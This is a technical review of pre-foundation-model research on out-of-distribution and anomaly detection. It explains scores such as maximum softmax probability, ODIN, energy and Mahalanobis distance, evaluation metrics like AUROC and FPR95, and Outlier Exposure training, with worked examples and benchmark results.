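# What became of out-of-distribution and anomaly detection research from before foundation models

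## Detecting unusual inputs: the problem, its measures and the safety case for it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when a machine-learning model in use receives inputs that differ in kind from its training data. The neighbouring field of anomaly detection is much older. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in it back to 1969. Research on out-of-distribution detection for deep neural networks took off in 2016 and for its first few years dealt mostly with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Researchers typically trained these classifiers from scratch on tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Much of the later work starts from a foundation model, a large model that people adapt to many tasks. Such a model is first trained on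 a very large general dataset (pretraining) and may then be trained further on a narrower task (fine-tuning).

### Why a classifier answers when no answer is right

Suppose a network can tell cats from dogs and someone shows it an airplane, an example from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

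p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The results are positive and add up to one whatever the picture shows, so no probability remains for "neither". With logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, the output is 98% cat. Logits of −5 and −9 also give 98% cat, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A picture that fits both classes badly can therefore get as confident a label as one that fits a class well. The exponential also turns small gaps between logits into large gaps in probability. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring class 73%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

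Developers could add a class for "something else", but they would need training examples of it, and it would have to cover everything that is neither a cat nor a dog. They have usually trained classifiers on the assumption that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD).

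Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct label is still one the model was trained on, as when a cat is photographed in fog. Semantic shift introduces classes the model wasn't trained on, and these can be near to or far from the training classes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier for apes and bears: a meerkat is near-OOD because it is also an animal, while a photograph of a house number is far-OOD. Anomaly detection differs mainly in treating the normal data as a single class. A one-class detector, for instance, learns only from normal examples and flags whatever lies far from them.

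### The safety case

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues made the safety argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five research problems about accidents. By accidents they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. One of the problems was "robustness to distributional change". Their running example is a cleaning robot that has found harsh cleaning materials useful on factory floors but could do a lot of harm with them in an office. The office may also contain pets, which the robot has never seen before and tries to wash with soap.

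Amodei and colleagues worried less about poor performance itself than about poor performance combined with high confidence. Some of them had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings make errors on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They also described hypothetical cases, including a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no human looks at the case, and an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity. They pointed out that a safety check, such as whether a route is clear, can itself depend on a trained model and so may also fail silently on unfamiliar data.

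In the paper's formal statement, developers train a model on a distribution p₀ and deploy it on a possibly different distribution p*, with plenty of labelled data from p₀ and little or none from p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should be one that "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can take conservative actions or ask a human. Google Research's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), combined both requirements in the question of how to ensure that a system "recognizes, and behaves robustly" when it is in an environment very different from its training environment.

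None of this is specific to image classifiers or unseen classes. As an experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested building a speech system with well-calibrated confidence on noisy and accented speech. They listed anomaly detection as one of several relevant areas and gave more space to other approaches, such as estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data. They also asked what a system should do after it detects a problem, since in an emergency there may be no time to ask anyone, and they considered that question mostly unexplored for agents that learn by acting. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who cited them four months later, took up the demand for known failure and provided standard tasks, measures and a simple baseline for others to beat. The convenience of this setup probably did much to shape later research in the field.

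### Accuracy, novelty and error

Research in this area has three related aims, and papers sometimes state one but measure another. The first is to stay accurate under shift, so that the ape-and-bear classifier still labels a bear in fog as a bear. The second is to detect shift by flagging inputs that come from a different distribution from the training data. The third is to detect the model's own errors by flagging inputs it gets wrong, whether or not they come from the training distribution.

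Shift can occur without error, as when the classifier labels the foggy bear correctly, and error can occur without shift, as when it labels a clear, typical photograph of an ape as a bear. The meerkat involves both, since every available answer is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues object that the standard test for OOD detection gives a detector credit for letting the mislabelled ape through, because that photograph counts as normal. Yet most papers in the area give the need to catch a classifier's failures as the reason for the work. Jaeger and colleagues would therefore score detectors on how well they catch those failures.

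This objection has force when the concern is a classifier's mistakes. It has less when the goal is to find novelty itself, as in a search for defects on an assembly line, and Jaeger and colleagues exempt that sort of anomaly detection. In some other settings, a correct answer on a shifted input is not good enough. Yang and colleagues mention medical images, where a hospital may want a model to decline anything unlike its training data. For most image classification, however, they think a model should cope with covariate shift, so a detector that rejects every foggy photograph works against that goal. Most OOD detection research therefore concentrates on semantic shift.

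The distinction matters in practice because a good detector of novel inputs can be a mediocre detector of a classifier's mistakes. When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from the separate research communities on failure detection, a plain softmax score did best overall. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that detectors designed for OOD detection that measure distances among a network's internal activations consistently do worse than the softmax score at predicting a classifier's errors. By 2021 the safety agenda also listed withstanding hazards ("Robustness") and identifying them ("Monitoring") as different problems (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, 2021).

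### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept the input. For example, four ID inputs might have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs might have confidences of 0.92, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. If the system accepts everything at 0.90 or above, it accepts three of the four ID inputs and one of the four OOD inputs, the one at 0.92. The false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that a detector wrongly flags, is 25%, because the system rejects the ID input at 0.60.

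These figures depend on the threshold, so researchers mostly report a measure that does not. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. The curve plots the share of one group accepted against the share of the other as the threshold moves from one end to the other. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of an ID and an OOD input, and a pair is ranked correctly when the ID input has the higher confidence. The ID inputs at 0.99 and 0.95 each have higher confidence than all four OOD inputs, the one at 0.90 has higher confidence than three, and the one at 0.60 has higher confidence than two. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 correct pairs out of 16, an AUROC of 81%. Random scores would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

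FPR95 fixes the threshold where the system accepts 95% of ID inputs and reports the share of OOD inputs that it then accepts as normal; lower is better. With only four ID inputs the system has to accept all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.60, two of the four OOD inputs get through, and FPR95 is 50%. Unfortunately the name has two meanings. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positive class, which yields the definition just given. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. (In the example both versions happen to come to 50%. In general they differ.)

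AUROC does not reflect how rare anomalies are, which is a serious limitation for safety monitoring. Suppose that 1,000,000 inputs include 100 anomalies, and that a detector catches 95% of the anomalies while wrongly flagging 5% of the normal inputs. Its AUROC must be above 90%, which looks excellent, but it raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, or about 526 false alarms for each real one. The problem is visible in recall and precision together. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, here 95%, and precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 0.19%.

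The same detector looks very different on a typical benchmark. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one anomalous input for every five normal ones, and at that ratio 79% of the detector's alarms would be real. They also reported a measure based on precision alongside AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel had done the same in 2016, warning that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. But a measure based on precision depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test set, so it helps only if that proportion is close to the one found in use.

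For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the detector could flag at most about one normal input in 10,000. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, 2023) reports, based on conversations with experts, that anti-virus makers tolerate false alarm rates of about that level or lower. The part of the ROC curve below a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 can contribute at most 0.01 percentage points to the AUROC, so two detectors with the same AUROC may differ completely in the only region such users care about.

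*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour for surveillance video detectors tested on the same dataset used to calibrate them, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the anomalous frames. At ten frames a second, that is nearly three quarters of the hour's 36,000 frames. A deployed system would presumably merge neighbouring frames into one alert, which would reduce the number of alarms, but with so many frames flagged it is hard to see how a guard could use the alerts.

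The right measure depends on who has to deal with the alarms. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff et al., 2020) describes a fraud analyst who can review a fixed number of top-ranked cases a day. The useful measure for that analyst is how many of those cases are real anomalies, and the rest of the ranking hardly matters.

### From 2016 to 2020, and afterwards

The main methods appeared quickly, between 2016 and 2020. In October 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class, as a score of how normal an input is. ODIN followed in 2017. Deep SVDD, a one-class detector, and a score based on Mahalanobis distance appeared in 2018. The Mahalanobis score uses an input's embedding, the vector of internal activations by which a network represents it. It measures how far the embedding lies from a cluster's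 centre, in units of the cluster's spread in each direction. Outlier Exposure, from December 2018, trains a detector on an auxiliary set of unusual examples so that it recognizes other unusual examples. Around the same time, several groups found that generative models, which learn the distribution of the data, could rate images from the wrong dataset as more likely than images from the right one. ImageNet-C, from 2019, addresses the other half of the 2016 goal by testing accuracy on corrupted photographs. The energy score followed in 2020.

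Language models brought different kinds of monitors, such as guard models, which are classifiers trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations to check a language model's inputs or outputs. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines guard models with detectors based on perplexity and on Mahalanobis distance, so at least some of the older terms are still in use.

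Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of inheritance, however, so for each of the ten cases that follow, the question is which of three things happened. People may still use the method, computing the same score or following the same training recipe on newer models. MSP on image classifiers clearly belongs here, since Shin and Kim still treat it as the standard baseline for predicting errors ten years on. Or researchers may have reused only the idea, keeping a principle such as learning from unusual examples but changing the data, the model and the training objective. Distinguishing these two outcomes is partly a matter of judgement, but a fair test is whether someone could apply the original formula to the new system without rewriting it.

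The remaining possibility is that people replaced the problem with one that no longer needs the method or the idea. Pretraining makes this realistic, because a model pretrained on a large share of the web's pictures and text has very probably processed airplanes, and it is unclear what would count as outside its training data. Feng and colleagues had this difficulty with existing guard models, whose developers had already trained them on vast safety datasets, so they trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset.

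## Scores read off a trained classifier: maximum softmax probability, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance

The way to detect unusual inputs with the least extra computation is to compute a score from numbers that a trained classifier already produces. Researchers call such scores post-hoc because they are computed after training and don't change the network. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN and the energy score use the logits, while the Mahalanobis score uses the embedding from which the network computes them.

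### Maximum softmax probability

As a formula, the baseline score of Hendrycks and Gimpel is

MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x)

They used it both to tell wrong predictions from right ones and to tell OOD inputs from ID inputs.

For images, they trained classifiers on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. With photographs of scenes as the OOD inputs, its AUROC was 95% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. For the MNIST classifier, the lowest OOD detection AUROC was 85%, on characters in printed typefaces.

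The text results varied more. A classifier of film reviews gave 95% when the OOD inputs were product reviews. For news topics, Hendrycks and Gimpel left some subjects out of training and used them as OOD inputs, which gave 95% on a collection of Reuters stories but 75% on one of newsgroup posts. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, gave 80% for tweets and only 61% for blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. In speech recognition, recordings with added background noise, such as traffic or restaurant chatter, gave 98% to 100%, and Chinese speech gave 85%.

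MSP can rank inputs well, but Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the score as the probability of being right. The part-of-speech program gave its chosen label an average probability of 93% on the blogs, and the digit classifier averaged 86% on the digits it got wrong. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier will sometimes be wrong when it assigns a probability of 86%. A developer therefore has to set an MSP threshold by looking at the scores of normal data, rather than picking a number like 90% because it sounds safe.

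They also found a case where MSP ranked inputs poorly. Noise barely affected a different speech network, whose error rate per snippet of sound was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. For this network MSP averaged an AUROC of only 80%, while an extra component, trained on artificially distorted examples to recognize abnormal input, averaged 97%. So MSP detected noise well when the noise caused recognition errors and much less well when it didn't, as one would expect of a score that measures the network's uncertainty and doesn't measure novelty directly.

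### ODIN: a temperature and a nudge

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score but changed how to compute it. Their method, ODIN, begins by dividing all logits by a number T, the temperature:

S(x; T) = max_k exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is MSP. Liang and colleagues used values up to 1,000, which make all the probabilities nearly equal. The small differences that remain are enough for a detector, which needs only the ranking of the scores, and the temperature can change that ranking. Take one input with logits (10, 8, 0) and another with (10, 7, 7). At T = 1 the scores are 0.88 and 0.91, so the first input looks more unusual, because its two highest logits are closer together. At T = 1,000 the scores are 0.3347 and 0.3340, so the second input looks more unusual. At high temperature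 the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others, which is 6 for the first input and 3 for the second.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) says the key to ODIN's success is that the temperature moves the score from probabilities back towards raw logits, and that this insight led other researchers to use the largest logit itself as a score. But ODIN moves the score only part of the way towards raw logits, because adding the same number to every logit still leaves S(x; T) unchanged at any temperature.

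The other ingredient is a small change to the picture:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇_x shows whether raising each pixel value would increase the score. ODIN moves every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the score, runs the altered picture through the network and uses the new score. Attackers use the same kind of calculation in the opposite direction to make a network misclassify a picture. Liang and colleagues found that the change tends to raise the score more for ID pictures than for OOD pictures, which widens the gap between their scores. ODIN needs an extra pass through the network and a gradient computation for each input.

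The reported gains were large but varied with the network. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet crops as OOD inputs, FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%, and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. For a Wide ResNet on the same data, FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%, and AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%.

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues chose T from ten values and ε from 21 by minimizing FPR95 on 1,000 images from that dataset, then tested on the remaining images. Their results are probably optimistic, because someone who deploys a detector rarely has a sample of the OOD inputs it will receive. However, Liang and colleagues report that it seemed not to matter which OOD images they used for tuning.

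Later results cast some doubt on that. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) also tuned ODIN on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network err, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, ODIN then caught 12.2% of photographs of house numbers. Plain MSP caught 20.3%, and ODIN tuned on house numbers caught 62.7%. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because adversarial images may just be a bad substitute for natural OOD images, but the later one shows that ODIN can do worse than MSP.

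### Energy: keeping the size of the logits

The energy score restores what softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as

E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

and recommended T = 1, after finding that higher temperatures made it worse. Lower energy means a more normal input. The sum is the denominator of the softmax function, so a classifier computes it already.

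Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (2, 1, 0.1) for one input and (12, 11, 10.1) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so MSP is 0.66 for both. For the first input, the exponentials of the logits sum to 7.39 + 2.72 + 1.11 ≈ 11.2, whose logarithm is about 2.4, so the energy is about −2.4. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10, to about −12.4, so the second input counts as much more normal under the energy score.

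Liu and colleagues put the relation between the two scores in one line:

log MSP(x) = E(x) + max_k z_k

For the two inputs this gives −2.4 + 2 = −0.4 and −12.4 + 12 = −0.4. ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel and MSP loses a signal that each term carries by itself. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture has an MSP of 1.0 and a house number has 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

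They also argue that energy has a better theoretical basis because it corresponds to the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training distribution. Training encourages a high logit on the correct class, which lowers the energy of the training examples. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because adding the same number to all the logits for an input leaves the training loss unchanged but changes the energy, so the loss alone doesn't determine that input's energy. In practice, trained networks mostly give familiar inputs larger logits, which is useful but not guaranteed.

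With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 33.0% over six OOD datasets, compared with 51.0% for MSP. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, so the gain was concentrated around one threshold. On images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so nearly three quarters of the OOD images still went undetected. ODIN had almost the same FPR95 as energy (35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 74.6% on CIFAR-100), so energy's main advantage was that it needed no tuning and no OOD data. Liu and colleagues also developed an energy-based training method, which, like Outlier Exposure, needs an auxiliary set of unusual images.

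New detectors still use the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) combines it with two other signals and corrects a flaw in it. A classifier may give some classes larger logits whatever the image shows, so *TriScore* measures the average logits on ID data and subtracts them before applying the standard energy formula.

### Mahalanobis distance: how far from every class

Lee and colleagues looked one step earlier in the network, at the embedding h(x) that the last layer turns into logits. Their starting point is a picture of the embeddings as a set of clouds, one for each class. First they compute the centre μ_c of each cloud from the training examples of class c. Then they measure how the examples scatter around their own centres and pool this over all classes into one covariance matrix Σ, which describes the shape that all the clouds share. The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest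 centre, measured in terms of that shape:

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

A high value means an unusual input.

Suppose a class forms a two-dimensional cloud centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the centre in ordinary distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared coordinate by its variance, which gives 4/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). The first point is therefore one standard deviation from the centre, while the second is four, and hardly any member of the class lies that far out.

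The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that a separate matrix for a class is unusable when the class has fewer examples than the embedding has dimensions, because the matrix is then not invertible. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and Lee and colleagues' ResNet embeddings had 512 dimensions. Pooling the classes gives 50,000 images to estimate a single matrix.

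The theoretical argument that each class's embeddings form a Gaussian cloud is suggestive at best. If every class had a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities would have the form that a softmax layer computes. Lee and colleagues concluded that the embeddings of a softmax classifier "might also" follow such distributions, but a softmax layer can work well on embeddings that don't. Their experiment gave better support, since assigning each image to the class with the nearest centre was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier.

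Their full method has two additions. It nudges the input as ODIN does, here to reduce the distance, and it computes distances at many layers of the network and combines them with learned weights. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the OOD inputs, they reported each step:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
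| Mahalanobis with input change | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with all layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance beats MSP but is well behind ODIN. It moves ahead of ODIN with two additions, a small nudge to the input and a weighted combination of scores from several layers, but both need tuning. Lee and colleagues set the size of the nudge and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset being tested.

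They knew this is often unrealistic and repeated the tests with adversarial images in place of OOD ones. Often the results hardly changed. But for the ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as OOD inputs, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4% and the share of house numbers caught from 91.9% to 41.9%, though the method still beat MSP.

Lee and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images. On one strong attack, it achieved an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier method. They also used the distance to add new classes to a classifier without retraining, by computing a centre for each new class and updating the covariance.

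### Near-OOD inputs and the relative distance

House numbers are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The Mahalanobis score did much worse on near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 74.9% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, compared with 80.1% for MSP.

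To find the cause, they split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding space. OOD images lay clearly farther out than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but about equally far out in the rest. The Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its own spread before adding them all up, so the many uninformative directions made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference.

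Their remedy was to fit one more Gaussian to all the training data together, ignoring the class labels, and to subtract the distance to it:

RMD_c(x) = M_c(x) − M_0(x)

M_c is the squared distance to class c, and M_0 is the squared distance under the overall Gaussian. The Relative Mahalanobis score is the smallest RMD_c over the classes.

A small example shows how the subtraction helps. Two classes of equal size have centres at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and each has a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall Gaussian is centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 26 horizontally, because the class centres are far apart, and 1 vertically. An ID input at (6, 3) belongs to the right-hand class but lies high up, and an OOD input at (2, 0) lies between the classes. Their plain squared distances to the nearest class centre are 1 + 9 = 10 and 9 + 0 = 9, so the ID input wrongly looks more unusual. Their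 squared distances under the overall Gaussian are 36/26 + 9 = 10.4 and 4/26 + 0 = 0.2. Subtracting these cancels the vertical terms, which don't help to distinguish the classes, and leaves −0.4 for the ID input and 8.8 for the OOD input.

With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the relative score raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, and on a benchmark of genetic sequences it raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%. As the genetics classifier trained longer, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative score improved along with the classifier. It beat MSP by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, 0.4 points with the two datasets swapped, and 2.5 points on the genetic sequences. The fix mostly brought Mahalanobis distance up to the level of MSP, the simplest baseline. On the CIFAR tests, starting from a large pretrained model made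 a much bigger difference than any choice among these scores.

### Deep ensembles

All these scores come from a single network. Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, average the probabilities from several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If one network gives 98% to cat and another gives 98% to dog, the average is about 50% each, so the ensemble has low confidence even though each network is confident. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and ensembling is rarely an option with a very large model that someone else has trained.

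### How the scores compare

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on OOD detection, many with their own choice of test data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran about 40 methods under one set of rules. They criticized the ODIN and Mahalanobis papers for using the test datasets for tuning, and tuned every method on separate images whose classes did not occur in the OOD tests. They also dropped some of the resized image sets from the ODIN paper, because visible artefacts made those images too easy to detect. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes. Their AUROCs for the scores discussed here follow, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it.

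| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |

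ODIN, which had once cut the false positive rate by a factor of eight, scores below MSP on near-OOD inputs in all four columns. Energy beats MSP on every far-OOD test and loses to it on three of the four near-OOD tests, though by less than a point each time. The plain Mahalanobis distance is close to chance on near-OOD ImageNet images. The version that combines many layers, which scored 99.1% in 2018, does even worse, at 49.7%. The networks and OOD datasets differ from those of 2018, so we can't attribute the whole drop to tuning, but tuning probably played a part.

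Zhang and colleagues found that no method, including the newer ones, consistently beat the others across datasets. The 2023 method ASH had the best post-hoc results on ImageNet-1K (78.2% near, 95.7% far) but was far below MSP on CIFAR-10 (75.3% near, 78.5% far). A nearest-neighbour score had the best post-hoc result on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 (90.6%) but was below MSP on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K.

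On ImageNet-1K, the best post-hoc score improved on the 2016 baseline by 10.5 points for far-OOD inputs and by 2.2 points for near-OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors, so some difference between the groups is built in. Changing the classifier helped more with the near-OOD inputs. When they combined ASH with a classifier trained on heavily altered copies of its training pictures, near-OOD AUROC rose to 82.2%. Li and colleagues argue from the weaknesses of such scores that the scores answer the wrong question.

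The ranking also depends on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) showed this for Mahalanobis distance by comparing two image models, both pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, on a hand-picked set of near-OOD photographs. The model with 84.5% classification accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%, while the more accurate model (87.1%) had an FPR95 of 58.2%.

The difference lay in the lengths of the embedding vectors. If the embeddings were Gaussian with a shared covariance, their lengths would vary little. In the worse detector they varied widely, both between and within classes. Long embeddings got high distances and short ones got low distances, whether the input was ID or OOD, and many OOD inputs had short embeddings. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors often accept a plain black picture as normal, because such a picture tends to produce weak activations and so a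 short embedding.

Müller and Hein's solution is to divide each embedding by its length before computing the centres and the covariance. Across 44 ImageNet models, this consistently improved on the usual Mahalanobis distance. With one large model, it lowered FPR95 on the near-OOD photographs to 18.4%, which they report as the best result so far. Mahalanobis distance had looked almost useless in the 2023 comparison two years earlier, but that comparison used different networks and did not normalise the embeddings.

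For image classifiers, these methods have clearly carried over to large pretrained models, often with their original formulas. Müller and Hein explain that the best models are pretrained on huge datasets, some of them not public, and that few users can change how that training works, so they mostly use scores that they can compute afterwards. Some scores are easier to apply to pretrained models than others. MSP requires class probabilities, so Ren and colleagues could not compute it for pretrained models that they had not yet fine-tuned as classifiers. Mahalanobis distance requires only embeddings and a set of normal examples, so researchers have also applied it to the internal activations of language models.

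## Outlier Exposure: training on examples of the unusual

MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance all depend on how a classifier happens to respond to inputs unlike its training data. Outlier Exposure (OE) trains the classifier to respond to such inputs in a chosen way. Developers rarely have examples of the unusual inputs a system will receive, so Hendrycks and colleagues substituted varied pictures and text, which are available in enormous quantities.

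### An extra term in the loss

Training a classifier means reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. OE adds a term for outliers, which have no correct class:

Loss = mean over normal data of [−log f_y(x)] + λ · mean over outliers of [H(U; f(x′))]

H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x′)

Here f_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, y is the correct class and k is the number of classes. H is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability. The number λ sets how much the outliers count.

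Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gets an airplane as an outlier and predicts (0.9, 0.1). The extra term is −½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) = ½(0.105 + 2.303) = 1.20. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.69, the minimum, and (0.99, 0.01) gives 2.31. Confident predictions make the term large because they leave some class with a probability near zero.

The derivative of the extra term with respect to the logit of class c is f_c − 1/k, which for the prediction (0.9, 0.1) is +0.4 for cat and −0.4 for dog. Training moves each logit against its derivative, so the cat logit falls and the dog logit rises until they are equal. The ordinary term still raises the cat logit on pictures of cats. To satisfy both terms, the network has to learn features that distinguish cats from airplanes, which ordinary training on cats and dogs does not require.

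The detector can still use MSP as its score. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned a trained classifier with the extra term, making ten passes over the normal data for images and two for text. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and chose these values using noise and distorted training pictures, such as pictures cut into 16 pieces and shuffled. Unlike the ODIN and Mahalanobis papers, they therefore did not tune on the test outliers.

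MSP is not quite the best match for this training, because it uses only the top class's probability, while the extra term depends on the probabilities of all classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used H as the score instead, average AUROC for a 200-class classifier rose from 92.2% to 95.5%.

### The outliers and the results

The classifiers trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 got their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Those pictures were too low in resolution for the classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) and Places365 (365 types of scene), so their outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The text classifiers got sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

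To keep training and test outliers apart, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture in the CIFAR datasets from Tiny Images, and every ImageNet-1K picture from ImageNet-22K. For the CIFAR tests, this left other pictures of the same kinds of object in Tiny Images.

The table gives averages over all the test outliers for each classifier. The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of image outliers or 90% of text outliers.

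| Classifier | False alarm rate, MSP | With OE | AUROC, MSP | With OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup topics | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Types of question | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

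These gains are much larger than those from most changes to the score, and accuracy on normal inputs fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the share of wrong labels from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with the outliers gave better results, with 4.26% wrong labels and a false alarm rate of 6.2%, but took longer.

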